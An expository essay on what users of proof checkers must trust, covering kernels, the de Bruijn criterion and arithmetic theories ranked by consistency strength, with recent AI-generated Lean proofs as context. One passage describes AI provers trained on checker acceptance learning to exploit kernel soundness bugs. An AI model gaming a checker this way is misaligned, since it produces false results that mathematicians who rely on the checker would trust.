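# Choosing a minimal trusted formal theory for checking machine-generated proofs

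## What a proof checker asks you to trust

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in an exact formal language and checks whether every step follows from a fixed set of assumptions. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm long or disputed proofs, and engineers use them to verify software and chips. Most are part of a proof assistant, a larger program in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs. AI systems most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013.

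AI systems now produce formal proofs that run to millions of lines, and often the only evidence that these proofs are right is that a checker accepted them. A user who relies on the checker has to trust the assumptions, the checking program and a few other things, but not the system that found the proof. The user may reasonably want the things they have to trust to be as modest as possible.

### Theories, proofs and a three-line check

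A *formal theory* consists of a language, axioms, and rules of inference. The language determines what counts as a sentence, the axioms are sentences that need no proof, and the rules produce new sentences from old ones. All three must be exact enough for a program to apply. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence is the theorem. The *base theory* is the formal theory whose axioms the user of a checker agrees to trust.

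Take a toy theory with two axioms, "Even(4)" and "Even(4) → Even(6)", where the arrow means "if … then". Its only rule is modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B. Here is a proof in it:

1. Even(4) (axiom 1)
2. Even(4) → Even(6) (axiom 2)
3. Even(6) (modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)

The checker compares line 1 with the first axiom, symbol by symbol, and finds a match. It does the same for line 2 and the second axiom. For line 3, it first checks that both cited lines come earlier in the list and that line 2 has the form A → B. Then it compares the part before the arrow with line 1, and the part after the arrow with line 3. Everything matches, so it accepts the proof. If line 3 had read "Even(7)", the last comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof. The procedure doesn't depend on what "even" means. Real checkers also have rules for quantifiers, equality and induction,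 but they do the same kind of work.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic, a contradiction yields a proof of every sentence, so a proof in an inconsistent theory is no evidence that its conclusion is true. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. If we add the axiom "Even(7)" to the toy theory, it stays consistent because nothing in it contradicts the new axiom, but it now proves a falsehood. People also call a checker sound if it accepts only what its theory proves.

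### Four places where an error can get in

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what the user thinks it means. *Trust*, a page on checking Lean proofs from outside Lean, reproduces Lean developer Mario Carneiro's list of these parts, which ranges from the logic to the operating system and cosmic rays. Four parts matter most here, and a fault in any one can let a wrong result through even if the other three work perfectly.

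Anyone who relies on a checked proof must also trust its axioms, and axioms that look harmless can contradict each other. Suppose a user adds the axioms x/x = 1 and 0/x = 0 for every number x. Setting x to 0 gives both 0/0 = 1 and 0/0 = 0, so 1 = 0, and every statement then follows by steps that any correct checker must accept. Lean has a command that prints the axioms behind a theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a careful user should expect to see only the three standard ones, since a theorem that depends on any other axiom is only as good as that axiom.

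The **kernel** is the part of the checker that decides whether a step is allowed. One common rule lets a proof go from a claim about every x to the same claim about any particular term. If a kernel applies this rule to the true sentence about numbers "for every x there is a y with y ≠ x" by simply replacing x with y, it gets "there is a y with y ≠ y", which is false. The substituted y has become bound by the quantifier "there is a y", an error called variable capture. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching prover for arithmetic, explains that replacing variable names with numbers does not remove the danger, because the kernel must still shift those numbers correctly at each quantifier. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a *soundness bug*.

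**The statement and its definitions.** Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a file defines a prime as a number p that is divisible by 1 and p, but omits the condition that no other number divides p. Every positive number is then prime, and the equation 2k = 1 + (2k − 1) proves the file's version of the conjecture in one line. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because the error is in the definition and not in the axioms or the deduction.

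A mistake that makes the statement too strong does less harm. Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed sentence, but a working kernel will never accept a proof of it.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library, Mathlib. The company Axiom had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

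**The compiler and the hardware.** A checker stores the result of each comparison in memory, perhaps as a single bit. If a stray particle flips that bit after the checker compares "Even(7)" with "Even(6)", the checker can treat them as matching and accept the forged line. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, mentions such soft errors, whose rate depends on altitude, among other things. He also describes a more ordinary weakness in HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. It runs on the programming language OCaml, which allowed programs to alter strings in place, so a program could prove a theorem correctly and then edit it to state something else.

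A proof depends more directly on the compiler when it relies on running compiled code. Lean allows this to speed up large calculations, but it can then accept a false theorem if the compiled program and the kernel would compute different answers. This worry has some basis, since *Who Watches the Watchers* reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program, found after a night of automated testing.

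### The de Bruijn criterion

The usual answer to these worries is the *de Bruijn criterion*, which requires that a small, independent program be able to check every proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who built one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s. For proof assistants, *QED at Large* (2020) states the criterion as a requirement that the system produce proof objects that a small kernel can verify. A complete proof object that an untrusted prover hands to the checker is called a *certificate*.

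A kernel is small if it is short enough for a person to read. Hales puts the kernel of HOL Light at about 400 lines, and Peano Lab's has 234. Everything outside the kernel can be complicated or badly written. A bug in a search procedure will waste time or produce certificates that the kernel rejects, but it cannot create a theorem.

This works because finding a proof and checking it are different tasks. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 might find them through patience, a trick or a lucky guess. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing which method was used. The same is true of proofs on a larger scale. Even if the search used a neural network that nobody can interpret, the result is a list of steps that a few hundred lines of code can check one at a time.

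*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used the proof checker Lean so that contributors did not have to vouch for one another. The project set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers and automated provers supplied answers, and Lean checked all of them. Earlier online collaborations had used human moderators to review contributions, which could not have worked for twenty million statements.

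The independence of checkers matters as well as the size of the kernel. Other people can easily rewrite a short kernel in another language, and a false theorem then passes only if both kernels wrongly accept it. *Trust* compares several checkers to overlapping circles, where the user relies only on the overlap being free of errors. But adding checkers doesn't help with a bad axiom or a wrong definition, since all of them receive the same ones.

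### Kinds of sentence

How much we have to trust a base theory depends on the kind of sentence we use it to prove. Logicians classify sentences about the natural numbers by their quantifiers. The examples in the table are about a lift's control program, which goes through numbered steps on a fixed test run, except in the last row, where the calls to the lift vary.

| Class | Form | Example | What running the program can show |
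|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Every search has a stated limit | In the first 1,000 steps, the doors never open between floors | Whether it is true or false |
| Σ1 | Some number n passes a test | At some step the lift reaches the top floor | That it is true, if it is |
| Π1 | Every number n passes a test | At no step do the doors open between floors | That it is false, if it is |
| Π2 | For every m, some n passes a test | For every list of calls, there is a step by which the lift has answered them all | Neither, in general |

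A "test" here is a check that a computer can always finish. The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is a Π1 sentence. It says that no three consecutive numbers are all "powerful", meaning divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves this only for numbers below that bound, using 3,524 certificates that Lean's kernel checked by calculation.

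The classes matter because consistency alone guarantees that a theory's Π1 theorems are true, provided the theory can carry out any particular calculation. Suppose such a theory proves a false Π1 sentence. Because the sentence is false, some number k fails its test, and the theory can prove this by doing the calculation for k. But the theory can also prove from the Π1 sentence that k passes, so it is inconsistent. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for Σ1 sentences. A consistent theory can prove that the lift reaches the top floor at some step when it never does, because no finite calculation shows that the claim is false.

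Conservative extensions allow a user to work in a large theory while trusting a small one. A theory U is a *conservative extension* of T if it contains T, usually with extra vocabulary, but proves nothing new in T's language. The simplest case is adding the word "prime" with its definition, since one can replace the word with its definition throughout any proof. In a partial version, U is conservative over T for Π1 sentences, which means that U may prove things T cannot, but no new Π1 sentences of T's language. Someone who trusts only T can then accept U's proof of such a sentence, because T also proves it, though the proof in T may be much longer. U is also consistent if T is, because "0 = 1" counts as a Π1 sentence and U cannot prove it unless T does.

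### When a machine writes the proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Buzzard's Xena post, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and a sign error has since invalidated three of those without any. Lean dominates this area, and the citation for a 2025 software award, quoted in the Lean (2026) slides, calls it the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics.

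Single proofs have grown too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on it, so Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines, or some 2,000 lines a page.

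There may be nobody who understood a machine-generated proof. This is a bigger change than the volume of proofs, which alone would only call for faster checkers. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, there was no paper to read, only about 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A human author who has proved the wrong statement usually notices, because the argument turns out suspiciously easy. Without such an author, someone has to deliberately compare the statement with the intended theorem, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this comparison is the part of the job that humans must keep doing.

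The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* notes that the definition was already in Mathlib, fits on one line and was not written by Alpöge. But in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

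Developers can train an AI prover by letting it make many attempts and reinforcing those that the checker accepts. An attempt that exploits a soundness bug gets the same reward as a real proof, so training can make exploits more common if the prover ever finds one. A kernel's clean record with human users is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, since those users were not looking for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference accordingly puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones.

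People who know Lean disagree about how much checker bugs matter in practice. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported hearing from better-informed people that these bugs seem to show up only in adversarial examples, and that a misstated theorem is the more likely fault. Another reader replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find a bug to exploit. Both could be right, given that Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* offers a wager that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Lean's strictest check, and that experts will need at least two days to find the flaw.

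All this makes a minimal trusted base attractive, but "minimal" could mean the fewest axioms, the weakest theory or the smallest program. Hales counts three axioms in HOL Light, and shows that its logic is consistent if ZFC, the usual set theory, is. Peano Lab checks proofs in Peano arithmetic, which is far weaker than HOL Light's logic but has infinitely many axioms, because its induction principle supplies one for each formula. Both kernels are a few hundred lines long, so they hardly differ in program size. Which of these should the user of a machine-generated proof ask for, the fewest axioms, the weakest theory or the smallest program, and what are the drawbacks of each?

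## The candidate theories, from weakest to strongest

Logicians have studied a long series of theories that can express arithmetic, from one with seven axioms about addition and multiplication up to set theories with enormous infinite sets. Nine of them matter for proof checking. Each theory in the series proves everything about the natural numbers that the weaker ones prove, and usually more, but its user has to trust more.

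The weaker theories differ mainly in how much *induction* they allow. Induction is the principle that every number has a property if 0 has it and it passes from each number to the next:

(A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(x + 1))) → ∀x A(x)

Here ∧ means "and", ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is an x". The principle is an axiom scheme, a template that gives one axiom for each formula A. A theory gets weaker if it allows only simple formulas in place of A.

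One measure of a theory's strength is which programs it can prove to halt. A function is *provably total* in a theory if some program computes it and the theory proves that this program halts on every input. For every sound theory, some computable functions are not provably total. To find one, list the programs that the theory proves to halt on every input, and let f(n) be one more than the largest output of the first n programs on input n. A computer can calculate f because all these programs halt, but no program on the list computes it.

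### Arithmetic with little or no induction

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has no induction at all. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number", + and ·. Buss (1998), in *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic*, gives these axioms, which hold for all x and y:

1. S(x) ≠ 0
2. S(x) = S(y) → x = y
3. x ≠ 0 → ∃y S(y) = x
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + S(y) = S(x + y)
6. x · 0 = 0
7. x · S(y) = x · y + x

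In words, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except 0 is a successor. The other four axioms define addition and multiplication step by step. Together, the seven axioms are enough for any particular calculation, so if a program halts on input 3 with output 7, Q proves that it does. But Q does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. Its axioms would still hold if the numbers included two extra objects a and b, each its own successor, with x + a = b and x + b = a for every x (and suitable values for the other sums and products). Then 0 + a would be b instead of a. Induction rules out such objects, and without it Q is too weak to serve as the base theory of a practical checker.

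Buss's theory S^1_2 adds just enough induction to reason about fast programs. Its language also has ≤, ⌊x/2⌋ (half of x, rounded down), |x| (the number of binary digits of x) and an operation called smash, x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|). For example, 5 has three binary digits, so 5 # 5 = 2⁹ = 512. Smash is there because substituting a term into a formula can make the formula as long as the product of the two lengths, and a theory that is to reason about proofs has to allow for that. There are 32 basic axioms without quantifiers, plus an unusual form of induction:

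(A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(⌊x/2⌋) → A(x))) → ∀x A(x)

Ordinary induction needs a million steps to get from 0 to 1,000,000, whereas this version needs 20. The formula A must belong to the class Σᵇ₁, which defines exactly the properties in NP, those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "x is composite" is such a property, since two factors are a solution. The provably total functions of S^1_2 are the *polynomial-time* functions, whose running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Buss also requires the formula that defines the function to be Σᵇ₁. The function 2^x is not among them, because its output has x + 1 binary digits, exponentially more than x has.

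*Formalization of bounded arithmetic*, a project in Lean, develops closely related theories and aims to certify the running time of programs. Lean has a single type for all propositions, so it has no direct way to restrict induction to propositions of a certain form. The project therefore has to represent the formulas of the weak theory as data and reason about them from outside the theory.

Elementary function arithmetic, or EFA, adds exponentiation. nLab's *elementary function arithmetic* defines it in a language with 0, 1, +, · and x^y. The axioms are those of Q, with x + 1 in place of S(x); the equations x⁰ = 1 and x^(y+1) = x^y · x; and induction for formulas in which every quantifier is bounded, as in "for every m less than n".

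Exponentiation has to be added as an axiom because of a theorem Rohit Parikh proved in 1971. Suppose all of a theory's axioms are bounded in this way, and the theory proves that for every x there is a y with some bounded property. Then it also proves that such a y exists below some expression in x in its own language. If the language has only + and ·, these expressions are polynomials. Since 2^x outgrows every polynomial, the theory can't prove that 2^x exists for every x.

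With exponentiation, the provably total functions are the *elementary* ones, which a program can compute in time bounded by a tower of exponentials of some fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^x)). *Number theory and elementary arithmetic* (2003) notes that the theory cannot prove that an iterated exponential function, where the height of the tower depends on the input, is total.

### From loops to full induction

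Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, has a symbol for every function that one can define by *primitive recursion*. Such a definition gives the value at 0 and a rule for getting each value from the last one:

f(x, 0) = g(x)
f(x, m + 1) = h(x, m, f(x, m))

The primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. An example is the tower function, defined by t(0) = 1 and t(m + 1) = 2^t(m). Its first five values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next has 19,729 decimal digits. The axioms of PRA are those of Q, the defining equations of all primitive recursive functions, and induction for formulas without quantifiers. The functions that PRA can prove total are exactly the primitive recursive ones. The best-known computable function outside this class is Ackermann's, which moves from addition to multiplication,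 powers, towers and so on as its first input increases.

The logic of ACL2, a prover that chip designers use, is similar in style to PRA but considerably stronger, because it also accepts recursive definitions whose termination depends on certain infinite orderings.

IΣ1 has the language of Q with ≤, the axioms of Q, and induction for Σ1 formulas, which have the form ∃y B(x, y) with B bounded. Buss proves that its provably total functions are again the primitive recursive ones, using a method that turns proofs into programs. Suppose a proof uses induction on ∃y B(x, y). The base case supplies a y for x = 0, and the induction step gives a way to turn a y for x into a y for x + 1. The program finds a y for any x by starting with the y for 0 and repeating that conversion x times, which is a loop of known length. PRA and IΣ1 also prove the same Π2 sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's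 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls them essentially the same system.

Peano arithmetic (PA) allows induction for every formula in the language of Q. *Classical Logic without Bivalance* (2025) lists six axioms and the induction scheme, omitting Q's third axiom because induction makes it redundant. PA proves that Ackermann's function is total by induction on the first input m, using the formula "for every n, the computation on m and n halts". This formula is not Σ1, because the quantifier "for every n" is unbounded, so IΣ1 does not allow the same argument.

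The provably total functions of PA go much further, and describing them takes *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The ones needed here are those below an ordinal called ε₀. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, writes them as finite nested lists, such as `[ ]`, `[[ ]]` and `[[[ ]], [ ]]`, in which no entry is larger than the one before it. They are ordered like words in a dictionary, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. So if a program attaches one of these ordinals to each of its steps and lowers it every time, the program must halt. PA proves total exactly the functions that such programs can compute starting from some fixed ordinal below ε₀.

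Peano Lab uses PA, and its *Language, notation, and trust* describes what it is like to work in a language with only 0, S, +, · and logic.

### Functions, sets and types

Higher-order logic, or HOL, sorts its objects into types. It starts with a type of truth values and an infinite type of individuals, and for any types A and B it has a type A → B of functions from A to B. A property of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values. In HOL Light, the three axioms are extensionality (two functions are equal if they always give the same value), choice (a way to pick an object with a given property, if there is one) and infinity. The axiom of infinity asserts that some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same value twice and yet leaves out some individual:

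∃f (∀x ∀y (f(x) = f(y) → x = y) ∧ ∃z ∀x f(x) ≠ z)

This is impossible on a finite type. HOL then proves induction as a single sentence about all properties of numbers, whereas PA needs a separate axiom for each formula. Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 use close relatives of this logic.

ZFC, the usual set theory, has only one symbol besides those of logic, ∈ for "is a member of". By its axioms, sets with the same members are equal, and no set can contain itself. Other axioms supply pairs, unions, an infinite set, and the set of all subsets of any set. The separation scheme lets one form the subset of a given set a that a formula A picks out:

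∀a ∃b ∀x (x ∈ b ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ A(x)))

Under the replacement scheme, the values that a definable function takes on a set also form a set. The axiom of choice lets one choose a member from each of infinitely many non-empty sets at once. Natural numbers are sets, with 0 the empty set and n + 1 the set {0, 1, …, n}. Induction then follows for any property that a formula of set theory can define. Metamath's main library uses ZFC, and Isabelle/ZF also uses set theory.

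Lean uses dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, such as the type of lists of length n. Propositions are also types, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking its type. Users can declare new *inductive types* by listing the constructors that build their objects. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and successor, and their declaration also provides a rule for induction on any property. Lean's three standard axioms are choice, propositional extensionality (equivalent propositions are equal) and a principle about quotients, which treat equivalent objects as equal.

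A type of all types would lead to a contradiction, so Lean has an infinite series of *universes*, each an object of the next. These universes make Lean slightly stronger than ZFC. An *inaccessible cardinal* is an infinite size so large that ZFC's operations on smaller sets never reach it, and ZFC cannot prove that one exists. *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts Carneiro's proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding, for each number n, an axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. A single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms.

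In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify part of a system that certifies, on a blockchain, that programs have run correctly. They cite Lean's strength as one reason for choosing it, along with its language and large library.

| Theory | Language | Axioms | Induction for | Provably total functions | Checker or project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
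| Q | 0, S, +, · | Seven | No formulas | Some functions of polynomial growth, such as + and · | None in wide use |
| S^1_2 | Q's, with ≤, halving, binary length, smash | 32 basic axioms, induction by halving | Σᵇ₁ formulas | Polynomial-time | *Formalization of bounded arithmetic* (related theories) |
| EFA | 0, 1, +, ·, powers | Q's, two for powers, induction | Bounded formulas | Elementary | None in wide use |
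| PRA | A symbol for each primitive recursive function | Q's, defining equations, induction | Formulas without quantifiers | Primitive recursive | ACL2 (stronger, similar style) |
| IΣ1 | 0, S, +, ·, ≤ | Q's, induction | Σ1 formulas | Primitive recursive | Foundation, a library of formal logic in Lean |
| PA | 0, S, +, · | Six of Q's, induction | All formulas of arithmetic | Recursive along ordinals below ε₀ | Peano Lab |
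| HOL | Typed functions | Extensionality, choice, infinity | All properties, in one sentence | Far more than PA, with no simple description | HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL |
| ZFC | ∈ | Axioms for building sets, separation, replacement, choice | Any property definable in set theory | More than HOL | Metamath, Isabelle/ZF |
| Lean's theory | Dependent types, universes | Typing rules, three axioms | Any property | The same as ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals | Lean and Mathlib |

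### Strength is not the same as expressiveness

A theory's strength depends on what it proves, and its expressiveness on what its language can state directly. Two theories can be equally strong but differ in expressiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZFC without the axiom of infinity has the same strength as PA. But we can describe finite sets directly in the language of set theory, while in PA we have to encode everything other than numbers as numbers.

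Buss codes the sequence ⟨3, 0, 4⟩, for example, by first writing the entries in binary with a comma in front of each. Zero is written as an empty string, so the result is ",11,,100". Replacing each comma by 01, each 0 by 10 and each 1 by 11 gives 0111110101111010, which is 32,122 in binary. Reading the binary digits two at a time recovers the sequence.

Peano Lab uses an older method of Gödel's, which needs only addition and multiplication. It stores a sequence as two numbers b and c together with a length. Dividing b by 1 + c, 1 + 2c, 1 + 3c and so on leaves the entries as remainders. For example, b = 108 and c = 4 encode ⟨3, 0, 4⟩, because dividing 108 by 5, 9 and 13 leaves remainders 3, 0 and 4. A suitable b always exists if the divisors are larger than the entries and no two of them share a factor. These codes get long faster than Buss's do, which matters in a theory as weak as S^1_2,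 where one has to control the size of numbers.

PA describes programs using numbers as codes. A run of a program is a sequence of memory states, so PA expresses "the program halts" as "there is a number that codes a sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one and the final one is a halting state". Formal proofs are finite sequences too, so PA can also express "T proves A" for any theory T in the table. But PA can't use codes to make statements about every function from the real numbers to the real numbers, as HOL can, because there are too many such functions for each to have its own number.

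The lack of negative numbers affects even simple statements. Bézout's identity states that if g is the greatest common divisor of a and b, there are integers x and y with ax + by = g. For 12 and 42, we have 12 · (−3) + 42 · 1 = 6. Peano Lab has no negative numbers and no subtraction, so it splits each coefficient into a positive part and a negative part, and moves the negative parts to the other side:

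a·x₊ + b·y₊ = g + a·x₋ + b·y₋

In the example, x₊ = 0, y₊ = 1, x₋ = 3 and y₋ = 0, and both sides equal 42. The language also has no symbol for the greatest common divisor, so a statement that mentions it has to spell out that g divides both a and b and that every common divisor of a and b divides g. "g divides a" is short for ∃q a = g · q.

A small language makes statements long. Peano Lab has 557 formal statements on the way to quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about square numbers and remainders. Written in the bare language, they take up 2,457,096 characters, compared with 107,386 in a reading edition with ordinary abbreviations. The kernel checks the long versions, so anyone who wants to know what has been proved has to either read those or trust the abbreviations. A small language keeps the kernel simple, but it can make the statements, which are also part of the trusted base,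 harder to check.

### Gödel's second theorem and the order of the theories

Since proofs have numerical codes, a theory of arithmetic can express its own consistency. For a theory T, let Con(T) be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Con(T) is Π1 because a computer can check whether a given number codes such a proof. Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* states that T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, contains Q, and has axioms that a program can recognise.

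The proof starts by constructing a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "T does not prove G". Suppose T did prove G. Then T could also verify that proof by calculation, and so prove "T proves G", which amounts to the negation of G. T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. But T can carry out this argument itself, which means that it proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and we have just seen that a consistent T cannot. (For Q this last part takes some extra work, since Q can hardly reason about proofs.)

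One theory has greater *consistency strength* than another if it proves that the other is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory is stronger than itself in this sense, so we can use it to put the theories in order:

Q = S^1_2 ≤ EFA < PRA = IΣ1 < PA < HOL < ZFC < Lean's theory

S^1_2 proves many more theorems than Q, but the two have the same consistency strength. In Q, one can define a class of numbers that provably contains 0, is closed under S, +, · and smash, and satisfies every theorem of S^1_2. A contradiction in S^1_2 would therefore translate into a contradiction in Q.

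Although EFA is stronger than Q in that it proves exponentiation total, Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed in 1987 that it does not prove Con(Q). EFA can prove that no proof made up entirely of bounded formulas leads to a contradiction. Extending this to all proofs requires converting them to that form, which can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the proof. EFA cannot prove that such towers always exist, but PRA can, and it proves EFA consistent.

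PRA and IΣ1 rank equally because they prove the same Π2 sentences, which include all Π1 sentences. If IΣ1 proved Con(PRA), which is Π1, PRA would prove it too, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. IΣ2 allows induction for formulas with one more quantifier alternation and proves Con(IΣ1). IΣ3 proves Con(IΣ2), and so on. PA contains all of these theories and proves each one consistent, but it cannot prove that their union is consistent, because their union is PA.

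In each remaining step, the stronger theory builds a structure that satisfies the axioms of the weaker one. HOL has the natural numbers as a complete infinite collection and can define which formulas of arithmetic are true of them, so it proves Con(PA). ZFC can build a set that contains all the types of HOL. An inaccessible cardinal provides a set that satisfies every axiom of ZFC.

Most of Lean's strength does not come from its three axioms. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) proves ZF (ZFC without choice) consistent in the type theory that underlies Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, using the law of excluded middle but no axiom of choice. The list of axioms that Lean can print for a theorem is therefore a poor guide to the strength its proof uses. In the Zulip Chat Archive of discussions among Lean users, one contributor pointed out that a constructive proof of the consistency of PA would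 appear to use no axioms. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Carneiro described work towards a tool that would check whether a given Lean proof can be replayed in ZFC.

Two theories can have equal consistency strength without being equally trustworthy. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent if ZFC is, but then the extra axiom is false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) uses this example to argue that Carneiro's consistency result is not enough by itself to show that theorems proved in Lean are true. A mathematician who accepts ZFC and inaccessible cardinals knows that Lean is consistent, but given a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, would need to know more before concluding that the conjecture is true.

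Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's theory and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of *second-order arithmetic*, a language for statements about numbers and sets of numbers. (The paper refers to "infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but its argument uses some finite number for each sentence.) Second-order arithmetic can express the twin prime conjecture and most of ordinary analysis. Their proof implies that one could translate Lean proofs of such sentences into set theory automatically, though they leave open whether this would be practical.

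### What a user risks by moving up

Any contradiction provable in a theory is also provable in every stronger theory that contains it, so moving up never reduces the risk of inconsistency. Moving from Q to S^1_2, or from PRA to IΣ1, doesn't increase that risk either. The other steps each require the user to accept something new. EFA assumes that 2^x exists for every x, and PRA assumes that any loop of fixed length finishes. PA adds induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers, which makes sense only if such formulas have a definite meaning. HOL adds infinite collections and all their subsets, ZFC adds much larger sets, and Lean adds inaccessible cardinals.

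Logicians seldom put numbers on the chance of a contradiction, but almost all of them consider it negligible up to PA. The best-known exception was Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, whose doubts began at EFA. Nelson objected that induction is circular, because the formulas used to explain what a number is already refer to all numbers. His own system, predicative arithmetic, includes only what is interpretable in Q. It includes smash, which Nelson invented, but does not prove that exponentiation is total. In *Is there a "naturally occurring" theorem provable in EFA*, Friedman (2006) quotes and answers a message from Rupert McCallum that gives the totality of exponentiation as an example of a theorem provable in EFA but not in predicative arithmetic.

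In 2011 Nelson announced a proof that a small part of PRA is inconsistent. As Chow recounts, Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but maintained that the consistency of PA was an open problem. *Elements* (Nelson 2015), an unfinished manuscript, sets out a 17-step plan for another attempt, which no one has made work. Any future claim of this kind should be easy to settle, because a proof of a contradiction in PA would be finite and a checker such as Peano Lab's could verify it.

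Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky raised doubts about PA in a 2010 lecture. No program can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, which numbers satisfy it, so if two proofs in PA reached opposite conclusions about a formula, we might be unable to tell which was right. Voevodsky seriously suspected that someone would eventually find such a contradiction. Chow replies that the consistency of PA has a proof as rigorous as any in mathematics, since the natural numbers satisfy all the axioms. This proof will convince anyone who finds the natural numbers and their properties clear, but Voevodsky questioned whether they are.

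Gerhard Gentzen's proof from the 1930s assumes less about infinite collections. It uses only PRA and the principle that certain descending sequences of ordinals below ε₀ end. PA cannot prove this principle, but it is a claim about finite nested lists that one can examine separately. The proof should help persuade someone who shares Voevodsky's worry, but not Nelson, who also rejected PRA.

Stronger theories call for more caution, because foundational systems have failed before. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logic in 1902, nine years after the first volume of Frege's work appeared. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that it was inconsistent. Both systems allowed collections that were too inclusive, which ZFC's axioms and Lean's universes are meant to prevent. Mathematicians have used ZFC heavily for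 about a century without finding a contradiction. Its most disputed axiom, choice, does not add to the risk, since Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC is consistent if ZF is.

The inaccessible cardinals in Lean add little worry for most set theorists. Carneiro remarked in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021) that they are among the weaker large cardinal assumptions that set theorists study. A more practical concern is that these results may not describe the theory Lean now implements. Carneiro analysed Lean 3, but Lean 4 changed the rules for some inductive types and for equality between structures. *Lean4Lean* reports that the older soundness proof therefore no longer applies directly.

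## Finite axiom lists and axiom schemes

Six of the nine candidate theories have infinitely many axioms in their usual form, because each includes an axiom scheme. A user who wants to read everything they agree to trust might prefer a finite list. Such lists exist for many theories, including some very strong ones, but they reduce what the user must trust by less than one might expect.

### What a scheme is

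Written out in full, the induction scheme of PA gives the following axiom for every formula A in the language of arithmetic:

∀y₁ … ∀yₖ [(A(0, y₁, …, yₖ) ∧ ∀x (A(x, y₁, …, yₖ) → A(S(x), y₁, …, yₖ))) → ∀x A(x, y₁, …, yₖ)]

Here y₁, …, yₖ are the other free variables of A, if it has any. The language of PA has no symbol A, so the scheme is not itself a sentence of PA, and a proof can only cite its instances. If A is "0 + x = x", the instance is:

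(0 + 0 = 0 ∧ ∀x (0 + x = x → 0 + S(x) = S(x))) → ∀x 0 + x = x

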